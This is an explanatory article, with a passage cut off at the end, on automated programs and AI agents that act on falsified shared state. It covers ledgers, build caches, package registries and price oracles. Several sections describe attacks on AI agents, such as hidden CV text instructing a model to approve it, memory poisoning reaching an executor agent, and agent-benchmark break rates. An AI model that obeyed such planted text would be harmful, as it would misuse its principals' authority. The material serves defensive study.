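# Automated systems that trust tampered shared state: documented failures and the defences against them

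## What does it mean for an automated system to trust shared state?

Shared state is data that one party can write and another party acts on. Examples include files on a common server, ledgers, caches, price feeds, and API responses (the replies one program gets when it queries another). An automated counterparty is a program or AI agent that acts on shared state without a person checking it first. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as editing a file or sending a payment. False shared state is mostly a computer security problem. Parts of the problem date from the 1970s, and interest in it has grown quickly since firms began to let AI agents act on each other's output.

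A program trusts a record when its next action depends on the record and nothing checks that the record is right after the program reads it and before it acts. By this definition, most programs trust most of what they read.

In an invented example used throughout, a seller ships crates of machine parts to a buyer. The seller's agent records each delivery in a ledger that both firms can read, and the buyer's agent pays on each entry. The entry for order 117 lists forty crates, so the buyer's agent pays for forty at the contract price, without anyone from the buyer's office checking the delivery at the loading dock.

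### Why programs accept what they read

Automated systems trust shared state partly because checking it is slow. The buyer installed a payment agent so that no clerk would have to compare delivery slips, and a check that waits for a clerk defeats that purpose. Checking also takes extra work. A real check needs a second source of information, which someone has to build. That source will occasionally disagree with the ledger for mundane reasons, and someone has to resolve those disagreements.

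The payment agent relies mainly, though, on the assumption that only the seller's agent has the password for writing to the ledger, so whatever is in the ledger came from the seller's agent. If the ledger's operator gives a haulage contractor write access, that assumption becomes false and the payment agent becomes less safe, even though its code hasn't changed. Build systems rely on much the same assumption when they fetch software packages from public registries, which is how the package compromises of 2026 spread.

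How far an AI agent trusts what it reads depends heavily on its design. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) ran the same language model in eight agent designs and attacked each through the channels it ordinarily reads, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs, shared memory and messages from other agents. A break was counted whenever the record of the agent's actions showed it going outside its goal or its authority. The mean break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. In tests on two of the designs, switching off persistent memory cut breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. The absolute rates are dated because the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is well behind what firms use in late 2026. The differences between designs should hold up better, since all eight used the same model and the differences persisted in a partial rerun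 with another one.

### Four ways an entry can be false

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sorts attacks by the attacker's position, the interactions the attack crosses and what finally fails. This reference uses its own, narrower sorting, based on where the falsehood got in. When the ledger wrongly gives forty crates for order 117, for example, we look for the point where the wrong number entered.

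An altered record is one that someone changed without authorization after it was correctly written. For example, the seller's agent correctly recorded four crates, but someone later broke into the server and changed the number to forty.

The entry may also have been false from the start, written with valid credentials or through a legitimate channel. A thief with the seller's password can write a false entry, and so can the seller, by reporting a delivery that never took place. Both cases involve misused authority, but nobody has tampered with the ledger.

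A manipulated source is harder to see. Suppose the seller's agent takes its count from a scanner at the warehouse gate, and a driver takes the same four crates past the scanner ten times. The agent accurately reports a count that the driver has inflated. Price oracles, which supply prices to programs on a blockchain, are vulnerable in the same way when they accurately report a price that someone has pushed up in a thinly traded market.

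The remaining case is honest error, which involves no attacker and includes mistakes, wrong settings and stale entries. For example, the scanner's installer may have set it to count cartons instead of crates, or the crates may have gone back to the seller on Wednesday while the entry still shows Tuesday's position.

The boundaries depend on people's intentions and rights, which the ledger does not record. If a clerk at the seller types forty instead of four, the entry is an honest error if the clerk's finger slipped and misused authority if the clerk meant it. The entry is identical in both cases, so the buyer's agent cannot tell them apart by examining the record more closely.

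### Unchanged, authentic, true

People who ask whether a record is "secure" often conflate three questions: whether anyone has changed it since it was written, who wrote it, and whether it is true. Standard cryptography provides good methods for detecting changes and verifying authorship, but none for establishing whether the record is true.

The basic tool for detecting change is the cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues for federal agencies, lists two properties that a good hash function needs. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that produce the same digest. NIST's older standard on hashing adds that any change to a message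 will almost certainly change its digest. The buyer can therefore compute the digest of the entry for order 117 on Tuesday, store it where the ledger's other users cannot write, and compute it again on Friday. If the digests differ, someone has changed the entry. If they match, the entry is the same as it was on Tuesday, though it may already have been wrong then.

A digital signature also helps show who wrote an entry. The seller keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The seller's agent uses the private key to compute a signature on the entry, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry. NIST points out that the signature can also be shown to a third party as evidence, because the signer cannot easily disown it.

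All of this depends on two conditions outside the mathematics. The private key must stay secret, and the buyer must know whose public key it is using. NIST observes that without the second condition, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim that the President of the United States had signed it. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for who owns a key, so the buyer then has to trust the authority.

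Now put the four kinds of false entry against the three questions, for a ledger in which the seller's agent signs every entry:

| Kind of false entry | Unchanged since signing? | Does the seller's signature check out? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record | No | No | No |
| Misused authority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulated source | Yes | Yes | True of the scanner's count, false of the crates |
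| Honest error | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the four rows pass both cryptographic tests. Adding signatures to the ledger is worthwhile because it protects a buyer against an intruder who alters the ledger on the server, but the buyer remains as exposed as before to a lying seller, a stolen key, or a scanner that has been fooled or badly configured.

### The confused deputy

The damage a false entry causes depends on what the system that reads it has the power to do. The classic account is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the operating-system designer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The company had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Its engineers wanted statistics on how customers used the language, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which held both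 the statistics file and the billing file. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy then looks for a faulty line of code and cannot find one. The compiler could not have refused file names in its own directory, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Blocking the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files open. The code was correct until somebody granted the new permission. Hardy attributes the underlying problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own installation, and being unable to indicate which one it was using for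 a given file.

The buyer's payment agent is in the same position. It may pay any of the buyer's open orders, while the seller has no power over the buyer's bank account. Suppose the seller submits an entry reporting delivery of order 171, which the buyer placed with a different firm. The agent finds that the order is open and that it has permission to pay, so it pays the seller who reported the delivery. It has used the buyer's authority to carry out the seller's request. Checking the signature on the entry would not have prevented this, because the seller did sign it.

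Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. In the ledger, the buyer would issue one token per order. The seller's agent would attach the token for order 117 to its entries but would have none for order 171, and the payment agent would have no general authority to pay without a token. Tymshare had first tried a simpler fix, a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

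*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a test of the same weakness among AI agents. The pipeline had four agents with different levels of privilege: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. One attack was memory poisoning, or planting false or malicious entries in memory that an agent later reads. Over 60 tasks and three repetitions, the poisoned memory reached the executor's actions in every undefended trial. An authorisation check built into the pipeline's structure contained the damage even where the models' judgement had failed. One small pipeline cannot give a general failure rate, but the result fits Hardy's diagnosis, because the useful fix restricted what a request could do and did not depend on an agent detecting the poisoned memory.

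### The gap between checking and using

A system that checks shared state carefully can still act on it after it has changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as checking a resource before using it when the resource can change in between and invalidate the check. For example, the buyer's agent reads forty crates in the ledger and confirms that the figure matches the order. While it prepares the payment, the seller's agent corrects the entry to thirty-six because four crates came back damaged. The buyer's agent still pays for forty. The error happens here without an attack, but an attacker who can time a change could use the same gap.

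Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the condition exactly. Let *s_c* be the state at the check, *s_u* the state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) whatever the action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

Ledgers change all the time, and a new entry for order 118 does no harm to a payment on order 117. The harm comes when the entry for order 117 itself changes between the check and the use, for example from forty crates to thirty-six, because the system then pays for a quantity it didn't check.

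Language models widen this gap because they are slow. An ordinary program may act a tiny fraction of a second after reading, while a model that reasons about what it has read can take seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers and found the problem across them. In one of their examples, an agent decides to buy because the displayed price is under the user's limit, but the price then refreshes while the confirm button stays where it was. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 ordinary multi-step agent tasks by hand and judged that 56 could contain a gap of this kind. In the runs they executed, 12% contained one before they added their defences and 8% did after.

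Re-checking the state just before acting on it leaves less time for it to change. In the browser study, this cut the window from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong made it shorter still by merging two tool calls into one operation, which reduced the average wait in one test environment from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The state can still change in the time that remains, and MITRE warns that narrowing the window "will not fix the problem". The full remedy is to lock the resource before the check and release it after the use. A browser agent can't lock someone else's web page, but two firms that run a ledger together can agree that no one edits an entry while a payment on it is in progress, so they have less reason to leave the window open.

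### What AI agents add

Everything so far could happen to a payment program from 1988. One change since then is the kind of thing the program reads. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describes AI agents as interacting either by direct messages or by changing an environment they share, often in free-form text where older distributed systems used rigid interfaces. An old payment program would read the order number and the quantity and ignore the box marked "notes". An AI agent also reads the notes, and buyers often want one for that reason, because a note such as "four crates damaged, replacements Thursday" is useful to know.

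Text in the notes can work as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Databases had a similar weakness for years, and programmers cured it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run data as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they predict what comes next from all the text in the prompt. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness. The article's advice is close to Hardy's, that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A payment agent that has just read the seller's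 notes should be able to do only what the seller could legitimately ask for.

Agents also pass on their conclusions. Suppose the buyer has a second agent that writes a weekly summary of supplier reliability from the ledger, and a third that places orders based on that summary. If someone corrects the false entry for order 117, the summary still credits the seller with forty crates, and the ordering agent has never seen the ledger. Shared state can bring an influence back after the original interaction is over, which Yang and colleagues treat as a distinct feature of it. They find far less research on cleaning up such influence than on its spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, attributes the speed of the spread to each agent's trust in the common store, which means corruption can spread faster than the safety checks on individual agents can catch it.

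Passing work from one agent to another can also lose the context that a later check would need. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give the example of an agent that extracts the wrong user number from a conversation. The next agent assumes the number is valid and looks up the wrong person's accounts. They argue that most existing security frameworks assume fixed control flow and clear trust boundaries, which multi-agent systems lack. Their catalogue of 193 threats came from a generative model's output, which experts then pruned, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of what does.

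Adding agents does not necessarily add independent checks, either. If three of the buyer's agents confirm forty crates and all three read the ledger, the buyer has one piece of evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that agents with a common model, prompt or source can agree without corroborating each other, and they cite work in which individually truthful reports led a group of agents to a false belief.

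They also caution against blaming the interaction for every failure in a system with several agents. They propose removing the connection and checking whether the failure remains. If the buyer's agent would have paid the same false claim had it arrived by email, then the shared ledger did not create the weakness, and securing the ledger will not fix it.

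## How did build systems and package registries pass on tampered software?

Software developers let machines act on each other's records long before AI agents existed, and they have documented the resulting failures in detail. A modern program consists largely of packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people wrote. Automated systems fetch the packages, combine them and publish the result, relying on shared state at each step.

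### Where a build reads shared state

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that turn source code into something users can install. A service such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI starts the jobs when a developer changes the code. Typical jobs install the packages the program needs, run tests, scan for security flaws and publish a new version. The pipeline builds whatever is in the repository where the project's code is stored, so anyone who can write to the repository can influence what users receive.

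A package registry is a public store of software packages. The main ones are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A registry checks that a publisher has permission to publish under a given name, but nobody there reads all the code before it is published. In PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff put the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day. A developer's machine installs a new version because the registry lists it under the right name.

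Version tags are easier to overlook. A tag is a readable label, such as v2.1, that points to one exact state of a project's code. Anyone with write access to the repository can usually move a tag to different code, and the next pipeline that uses v2.1 will get the new code under the old name. A digest can't be moved this way because it is computed from the code itself, but developers prefer tags in their pipelines because digests are long.

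A build cache keeps downloaded packages between jobs to save time. Each entry has a key, typically computed from the project's list of packages. If a job finds an entry with a matching key, it uses the contents instead of downloading the packages again. Any job that can write to the cache can therefore affect what a later job runs.

In 2020 investigators found that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, and hidden a backdoor in updates that the company then signed and sent to thousands of customers. A contributor to xz, a compression tool for Linux, spent about two years earning the project's trust, then used that trust to release versions with a backdoor in 2024.

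### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes, without stealing a maintainer's npm password or token. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, explains how the attacker did it.

The attack began with a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can send to an open-source project. GitHub would not run TanStack's main tests on it until a maintainer approved them, and no one did. But a smaller job, which measured how a change would affect the size of the finished library, used a trigger called pull_request_target. Jobs with this trigger run without approval and in the context of the project's own repository. The job fetched and built the proposed code, so the attacker's code was running in that context by 11:11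 UTC.

The job's developer had foreseen part of the danger, and a comment in the configuration explained that this job ran untrusted code with read-only permissions while a separate job posted the results. *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, by the security firm SafeDep, explains that GitHub's permission settings did not cover the cache, so a "read-only" job could still write to it. The release process used the same cache. At 11:29 the job saved a poisoned entry under the key that the release process would look up. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changes.

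The entry then sat in the cache for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release process. The process found the entry under the expected key, restored it and ran the attacker's code during the build.

TanStack used trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts packages from a named release process that proves its identity with a short-lived token, so its pipeline held no long-lived npm password for the malicious code to steal. PyPI recommends this arrangement because a stolen token soon expires. But the code was already running inside TanStack's release process, so it obtained a token there and used it to publish directly to npm. npm received the first batch of tampered packages at 19:20 and the second at 19:26, even though tests failed in both release runs and TanStack's own publishing step never ran.

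SafeDep describes this last step differently, saying the attacker published with a stolen GitHub access token. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) reports that the uploads carried the project's legitimate publishing identity, which supports TanStack's version.

Four assumptions failed along the way:

- The engineers who split the measuring job in two assumed that code with read-only permissions could not affect later jobs.
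- The release process was safe only if every cache entry under the right key came from a trusted job.
- npm's check established that a request came from TanStack's release process, and left open which code inside that process had sent it.
- Developers who installed the new versions assumed that TanStack had meant to publish them.

Much like Hardy's compiler, the release process had its own authority and ended up using it for an outsider. TanStack says the cache worked "entirely as designed". Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had written publicly about this kind of cache poisoning in 2024. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces an attack on Ultralytics, another open-source project, to the same trigger and a poisoned GitHub cache.

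### How outsiders caught it, and what changed

TanStack had no alerts on its own publishing and learned of the attack from outsiders. At about 19:50 a researcher with the username carlini posted a technical analysis and a list of 14 affected packages. Elsewhere the postmortem credits Ashish Kurmi of the security firm StepSecurity, and Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, attributes the detection to the firm's AI package analyser. The two may have found the attack independently. TanStack puts the detection delay at about 20 minutes, but its own timeline places the public report half an hour after the first upload.

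Luck helped expose the attack, because the attacker's code broke the tests. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages took more time than finding them, because npm does not let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could mark the versions as unsafe, but had to wait for npm's staff to take most of them down.

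Meanwhile, the malware collected credentials from machines that installed it. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment, with no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

TanStack emptied its caches and changed the measuring job's trigger that evening. About an hour later it gave the cache a new key, and the next morning it switched off caching in the shared setup. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that the project also pinned every ready-made pipeline step to an exact commit (a saved state of the code, identified by its digest) and planned to let only core maintainers change its pipeline files. Its members disagreed about whether to accept pull requests by invitation only, since many future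 maintainers start by sending one uninvited.

GitHub, which also owns npm, made a wider fix in June that stops jobs with less trusted triggers from modifying the shared cache (*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, 2026). This closes the route even for projects that never audit their pipelines, as TanStack admits it had not. npm also now offers staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have stopped the TanStack uploads, provided the maintainer checked them before approving. Staged publishing is optional, and it brings back the wait for a person that automation was supposed to remove.

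### Malware that uses each victim's authority

The TanStack malware also tried to spread by itself, as the first Shai-Hulud worm had done in September 2025. That worm infected hundreds of npm packages. When a developer installed one, the malware searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it released infected versions of the developer's own packages, which then spread the worm to their users. npm accepted these uploads because each came with a valid token. The attacks of May 2026 were part of a campaign that researchers called Mini Shai-Hulud. It reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, according to a notice from LiteLLM, a project that attackers had hit two months earlier.

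### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, is an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it in their pipelines, sometimes alongside the credentials that other jobs need. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that an attacker first got into Trivy through a job with the pull_request_target trigger, the same weak point as at TanStack.

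On 19 March 2026 the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner. They also rewrote all but one of the version tags of trivy-action, the ready-made step that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that 76 of 77 tags were rewritten, while BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports 75 of 76. A pipeline that had used the same tag for months could now receive malware, even though nobody had edited it.

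LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives software one interface to many companies' AI models, and it often holds the account keys for all of them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the company's compromise to the security scan in its build pipeline. The pipeline fetched the scanner, Trivy, without specifying an exact version. All of the pipeline's jobs shared one environment, so the scanner could read long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere, which it did not need.

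LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, and trivy-action is a GitHub component, so LiteLLM probably received the malicious scanner release rather than one of the rewritten tags. Either way, whoever controlled Trivy's releases that day could choose what code the pipeline ran.

On 24 March the attackers used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, while its main source code stayed clean. FutureSearch, a company whose staff helped uncover the attack, found that neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. Comparing PyPI with the repository would have exposed the mismatch, but a normal installation does not do this.

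The discovery was partly an accident. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself without limit. After one computer ran out of memory, its user, McMahon, traced the problem to the newly installed package and published the findings.

### How long were the LiteLLM packages exposed?

Accounts of how long the exposure lasted differ by more than two hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. An alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

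PyPI's figure of two and a half hours is the most credible, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and its numbers are consistent. By its estimate, people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. If all 119,000 downloads of the bad versions had happened in 40 minutes, the rate would have been nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for the whole package. Over two and a half hours, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. LiteLLM's advice is more cautious than its 40-minute figure, since it covers everyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC.

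### Pinning and waiting

PyPI estimates from the same figures that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning that they took the newest version. Pinning, which means naming an exact version in advance, would have protected those users. It did protect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program built with fixed versions. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version rules that allowed the malicious releases.

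Pinning to a version tag is weak protection because someone can move the tag to a different commit, as Trivy's users found. PyPI recommends pinning pipeline steps to exact commits and pinning packages with a lock file, which lists each package with a digest of its contents. Unlike a list of version numbers alone, the digests make installation fail if someone later swaps a package's contents.

Pinning a package to an exact digest locks in whatever it contained at the time, even if it had already been tampered with. A developer who pinned LiteLLM at noon on 24 March could have locked in the malware, and the digest would have matched. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone updates the pin.

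PyPI therefore recommends combining lock files with a cooldown, a rule that ignores versions newer than a set age, such as three days. Since July 2026, GitHub's update service, Dependabot, has waited three days by default, except for security updates. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the TanStack compromise and the March compromise of LiteLLM. But a delay helps only if someone examines the package in the meantime, and McMahon found the March malware by running it. As more users wait, detection depends more on firms that scan new releases automatically.

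### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. It separated the jobs, began replacing stored passwords with short-lived credentials, and started signing its Docker images. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to check whether a release came from LiteLLM, even if someone had used stolen credentials to publish it.

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of the software. Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at the company had committed to a public repository in May. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that the company noticed at the time and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into an internal tool and steal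 a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. According to LiteLLM's incident report, summarised in Neely's *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (2026), the attacker then pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository, which the pipeline processed like any other release.

The March attack had bypassed the pipeline, so users could have identified genuine releases by the pipeline's signature. In October the malicious release had that signature too. The October attack also affected the official Docker images, which had been safe in March. The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and Docker tags such as "latest" pointed to infected images for almost an hour after that (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). Martin reports that the cloud-security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package.

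### Which kinds of falsehood these were

In all these cases, a machine accepted harmful software because it appeared to have the right name or come from the right place. Usually the name or source was in fact correct.

| Case | What the next machine relied on | Kind of falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A signed update | Altered record, which the company then signed |
| xz, 2024 | A maintainer's release | Misused authority |
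| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | New versions on npm | Misused authority |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Existing version tags | Altered record, by means of stolen credentials |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | New versions on PyPI | Misused authority |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A cache entry, then new versions on npm | Misused authority, both times |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A signed release | Misused authority, then a manipulated source |

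Trivy's tags count as altered records because they were correct until attackers changed them without authorization, even though the attackers needed stolen credentials to do so. In LiteLLM's October release, the signature accurately recorded that the official pipeline had built the package, but the attacker had manipulated the pipeline's inputs.

Comparing digests would have caught the rewritten Trivy tags, because users could have known the correct digests beforehand. The malicious TanStack and LiteLLM versions were new releases, so there was no earlier correct digest to compare against and the check would have missed them.

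Every case in the table was deliberate, though mistakes helped make several of them possible, such as LiteLLM forgetting to revoke a key. LiteLLM also reports an honest error from January 2026, when someone merged a badly formatted entry into the price list that copies of LiteLLM read to track what each model costs. Those copies silently fell back on an old local list, and some users lost cost tracking for newer models until a developer reversed the change about 20 minutes later.

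## How have automated markets and lenders acted on false prices?

Lending programs on blockchains, like the copies of LiteLLM that read a shared price list, take prices from a source they do not control, but they also lend money based on those prices. They complete a loan in seconds and usually cannot reverse it, so a false price can cause a loss before anyone has checked it.

### How an automated lender uses a price

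A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. A lending protocol is a set of smart contracts that lets depositors earn interest by lending tokens to borrowers. Because the borrowers are anonymous and can't be sued, the protocol requires collateral worth more than the loan. Smart contracts cannot look up prices in outside markets, as Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* explains, so the protocol reads the collateral's price from a price oracle.

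Suppose a lender allows loans of up to 80% of the collateral's value. If a borrower has deposited *C* tokens, the oracle reports a price *p*, and the borrower owes *D*, the lender computes a health factor:

*H* = 0.8 × *C* × *p* / *D*

The lender grants a new loan only if *H* stays at 1 or above. If *H* later drops below 1, the protocol lets anyone repay some of the debt in exchange for collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and the discount rewards the liquidator for acting quickly. Liquidation protects depositors from bad debt, which is debt that the collateral no longer covers.

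Now take a borrower who has deposited 1,000 tokens, truly worth $1 each, and owes $780:

| Price the oracle reports | Borrowing limit | Health factor | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $800 | 1.03 | The borrower can take another $20 |
| $0.97 | $776 | 0.99 | Liquidators can take collateral |
| $100 | $80,000 | 103 | The borrower can take another $79,220 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. At a reported price of $100, the borrower can take the $79,220 and never repay it, leaving the depositors with collateral worth $1,000. At $0.97, the depositors are safe, but the borrower needlessly loses collateral at a discount. A small error can cause this loss if the borrower is close to the limit.

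### YieldBlox, February 2026

On 22 February 2026 an attacker borrowed about $10 million from a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain against collateral worth far less. An online collective called YieldBlox DAO ran the pool on Blend, a lending protocol from the developer Script3. The collateral was USTRY, a token that represents US Treasury bonds and normally traded at about $1.05.

The pool got its USTRY price from an oracle called Reflector, which averaged five minutes of trades on Stellar's own exchange and gave larger trades more weight. This works well in a busy market, but Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* reports that the market maker, a trader who keeps standing offers to buy and sell, had withdrawn, and that less than a dollar's worth of USTRY was changing hands per hour. Shortly after midnight UTC, the attacker made a trade at about 100 times the usual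 price. No other trades diluted it, so Reflector published a price of almost $107.

According to Blockaid, a security firm that helped with the response, the pool had a safeguard that rejected any price more than 10% away from the previous one. The manipulated price lasted for two updates, so the second false price matched the first and passed. *Yieldblox*, from Rekt, an outlet with anonymous writers, says the pool had no such check. But its timeline fits Blockaid's account better, because the attacker borrowed only after the second update.

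Blend's code did what its developers had specified. Rekt describes a $125,000 review contest in 2025 centred on one requirement, that nobody could take funds out of a pool without an adequate health factor. The contest did not cover the oracle. The attack did not violate the requirement, because the health factor was adequate at $107 a token.

The companies involved disagreed about who was at fault. Script3 said someone had manipulated the oracle, which then misreported the price. Reflector replied that it had "quoted correct prices" and that nobody could price a market with almost no trading. Web3 Is Going Just Great reproduces Reflector's statement in *YieldBlox lending pool drained of $10.2 million*. In *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026), BlockSec blames YieldBlox DAO for configuring the pool to rely on that market.

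Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* distinguishes market failures, such as when traders push a $100 asset to $200 and the oracle reports $200, from oracle failures, such as when the asset still trades at $100 but the oracle reports $70. By this distinction, Reflector has a point in blaming the manipulated sources for the false price. However, Chainlink, which sells oracles, also counts it as an oracle failure when a feed covers only a thinly traded part of an asset's market. Anyone could also have estimated the value of a token representing Treasury bonds without consulting Stellar's exchange. BlockSec's answer is the most useful for preventing a repeat, because a pool's operator chooses both the collateral and the price source.

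Published accounts agree that the attacker took about 61.2 million XLM, Stellar's currency, and 1 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Their loss figures range from $10.2 million to $10.97 million, probably because they used different XLM prices. The operators of Stellar's main validators, the computers that confirm transactions, then froze about 48 million XLM by refusing transactions from the attacker's accounts. Script3 promised to compensate depositors in full.

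### Ostium, July 2026

Ostium is an exchange where customers bet on the prices of currencies, shares and cryptocurrencies, and a shared vault of investors' money pays the winners. On 15 July 2026 an attacker took 23,752,746 USDC from the vault in about five minutes, according to QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026). The attacker gave Ostium false prices and did not need to move any market.

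Ostium's prices come from a system outside the blockchain that signs each report. A smart contract checks whether the signer is on an approved list. Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door* points out that this check verifies the signer but not the price. According to Rekt's *Ostium*, the false reports priced Bitcoin at $5,000 when the attacker opened a position and at about $60,000 when the attacker closed it, within a single transaction. QuillAudits found no rule that compared a report with recent prices or a second source, so Ostium paid out on a twelvefold rise that had not happened.

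This was misused authority, like a false delivery entry that the seller's agent had signed.

It is less clear how the attacker obtained the signatures. Galaxy Research says the attacker held an approved signing key and the credentials of an approved delivery service. Ostium's post-mortem, as summarised in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), describes only unauthorised access to systems outside the blockchain. The blockchain record cannot show whether the attacker copied the key or made Ostium's server sign false prices, because the signature would be the same in either case.

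Rekt reports that Zellic, which audited the code, warned Ostium in November 2025 that a compromised delivery service could cause problems beyond those Zellic had listed. Ostium fixed the one example in the warning. It assumed that the delivery services were trustworthy, and its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded any flaw that depended on a compromised delivery service.

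The first reported loss, $18 million, was too low. The Block's *Ostium pauses trading after apparent $18 million vault exploit* (2026) took that figure from an alert Blockaid sent during the theft. Ostium later confirmed a loss of $23.75 million. The attacker did not reach customers' own deposits, which were in a separate contract.

QuillAudits recommends requiring several independent signers and comparing each report with an outside price. Others have called for limits on how fast money can leave such platforms. Galaxy Research opposes these limits because they would also delay honest users, and because regulators could cite them as proof that a platform can freeze funds on request. These are real drawbacks, but investors in a vault that an attacker can empty in five minutes might reasonably accept them.

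### Aave, March 2026

At Aave, a large lending protocol, the false price came from a safeguard against false prices. Many Aave customers borrow against wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against a related token, stETH, as it earns interest. A sudden jump in the exchange rate between them would suggest manipulation, so Aave caps the rate it will accept. The *Post-Mortem* that Aave's contractor Chaos Labs published describes the cap in roughly these terms:

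cap = reference rate + the growth allowed since the reference date

The reference rate had been 1.1572 for over a year. This did no harm while the date stored with it was equally old, because the formula then allowed for more than a year's growth. On 10 March 2026, an automated agent run by Chaos Labs tried to replace the rate with the one from seven days earlier, about 1.2282. The smart contract lets the reference rate rise by at most 3% every three days, so the rate rose only to 1.1919. The contract did not limit changes to the date, so the date moved to seven days before the update.

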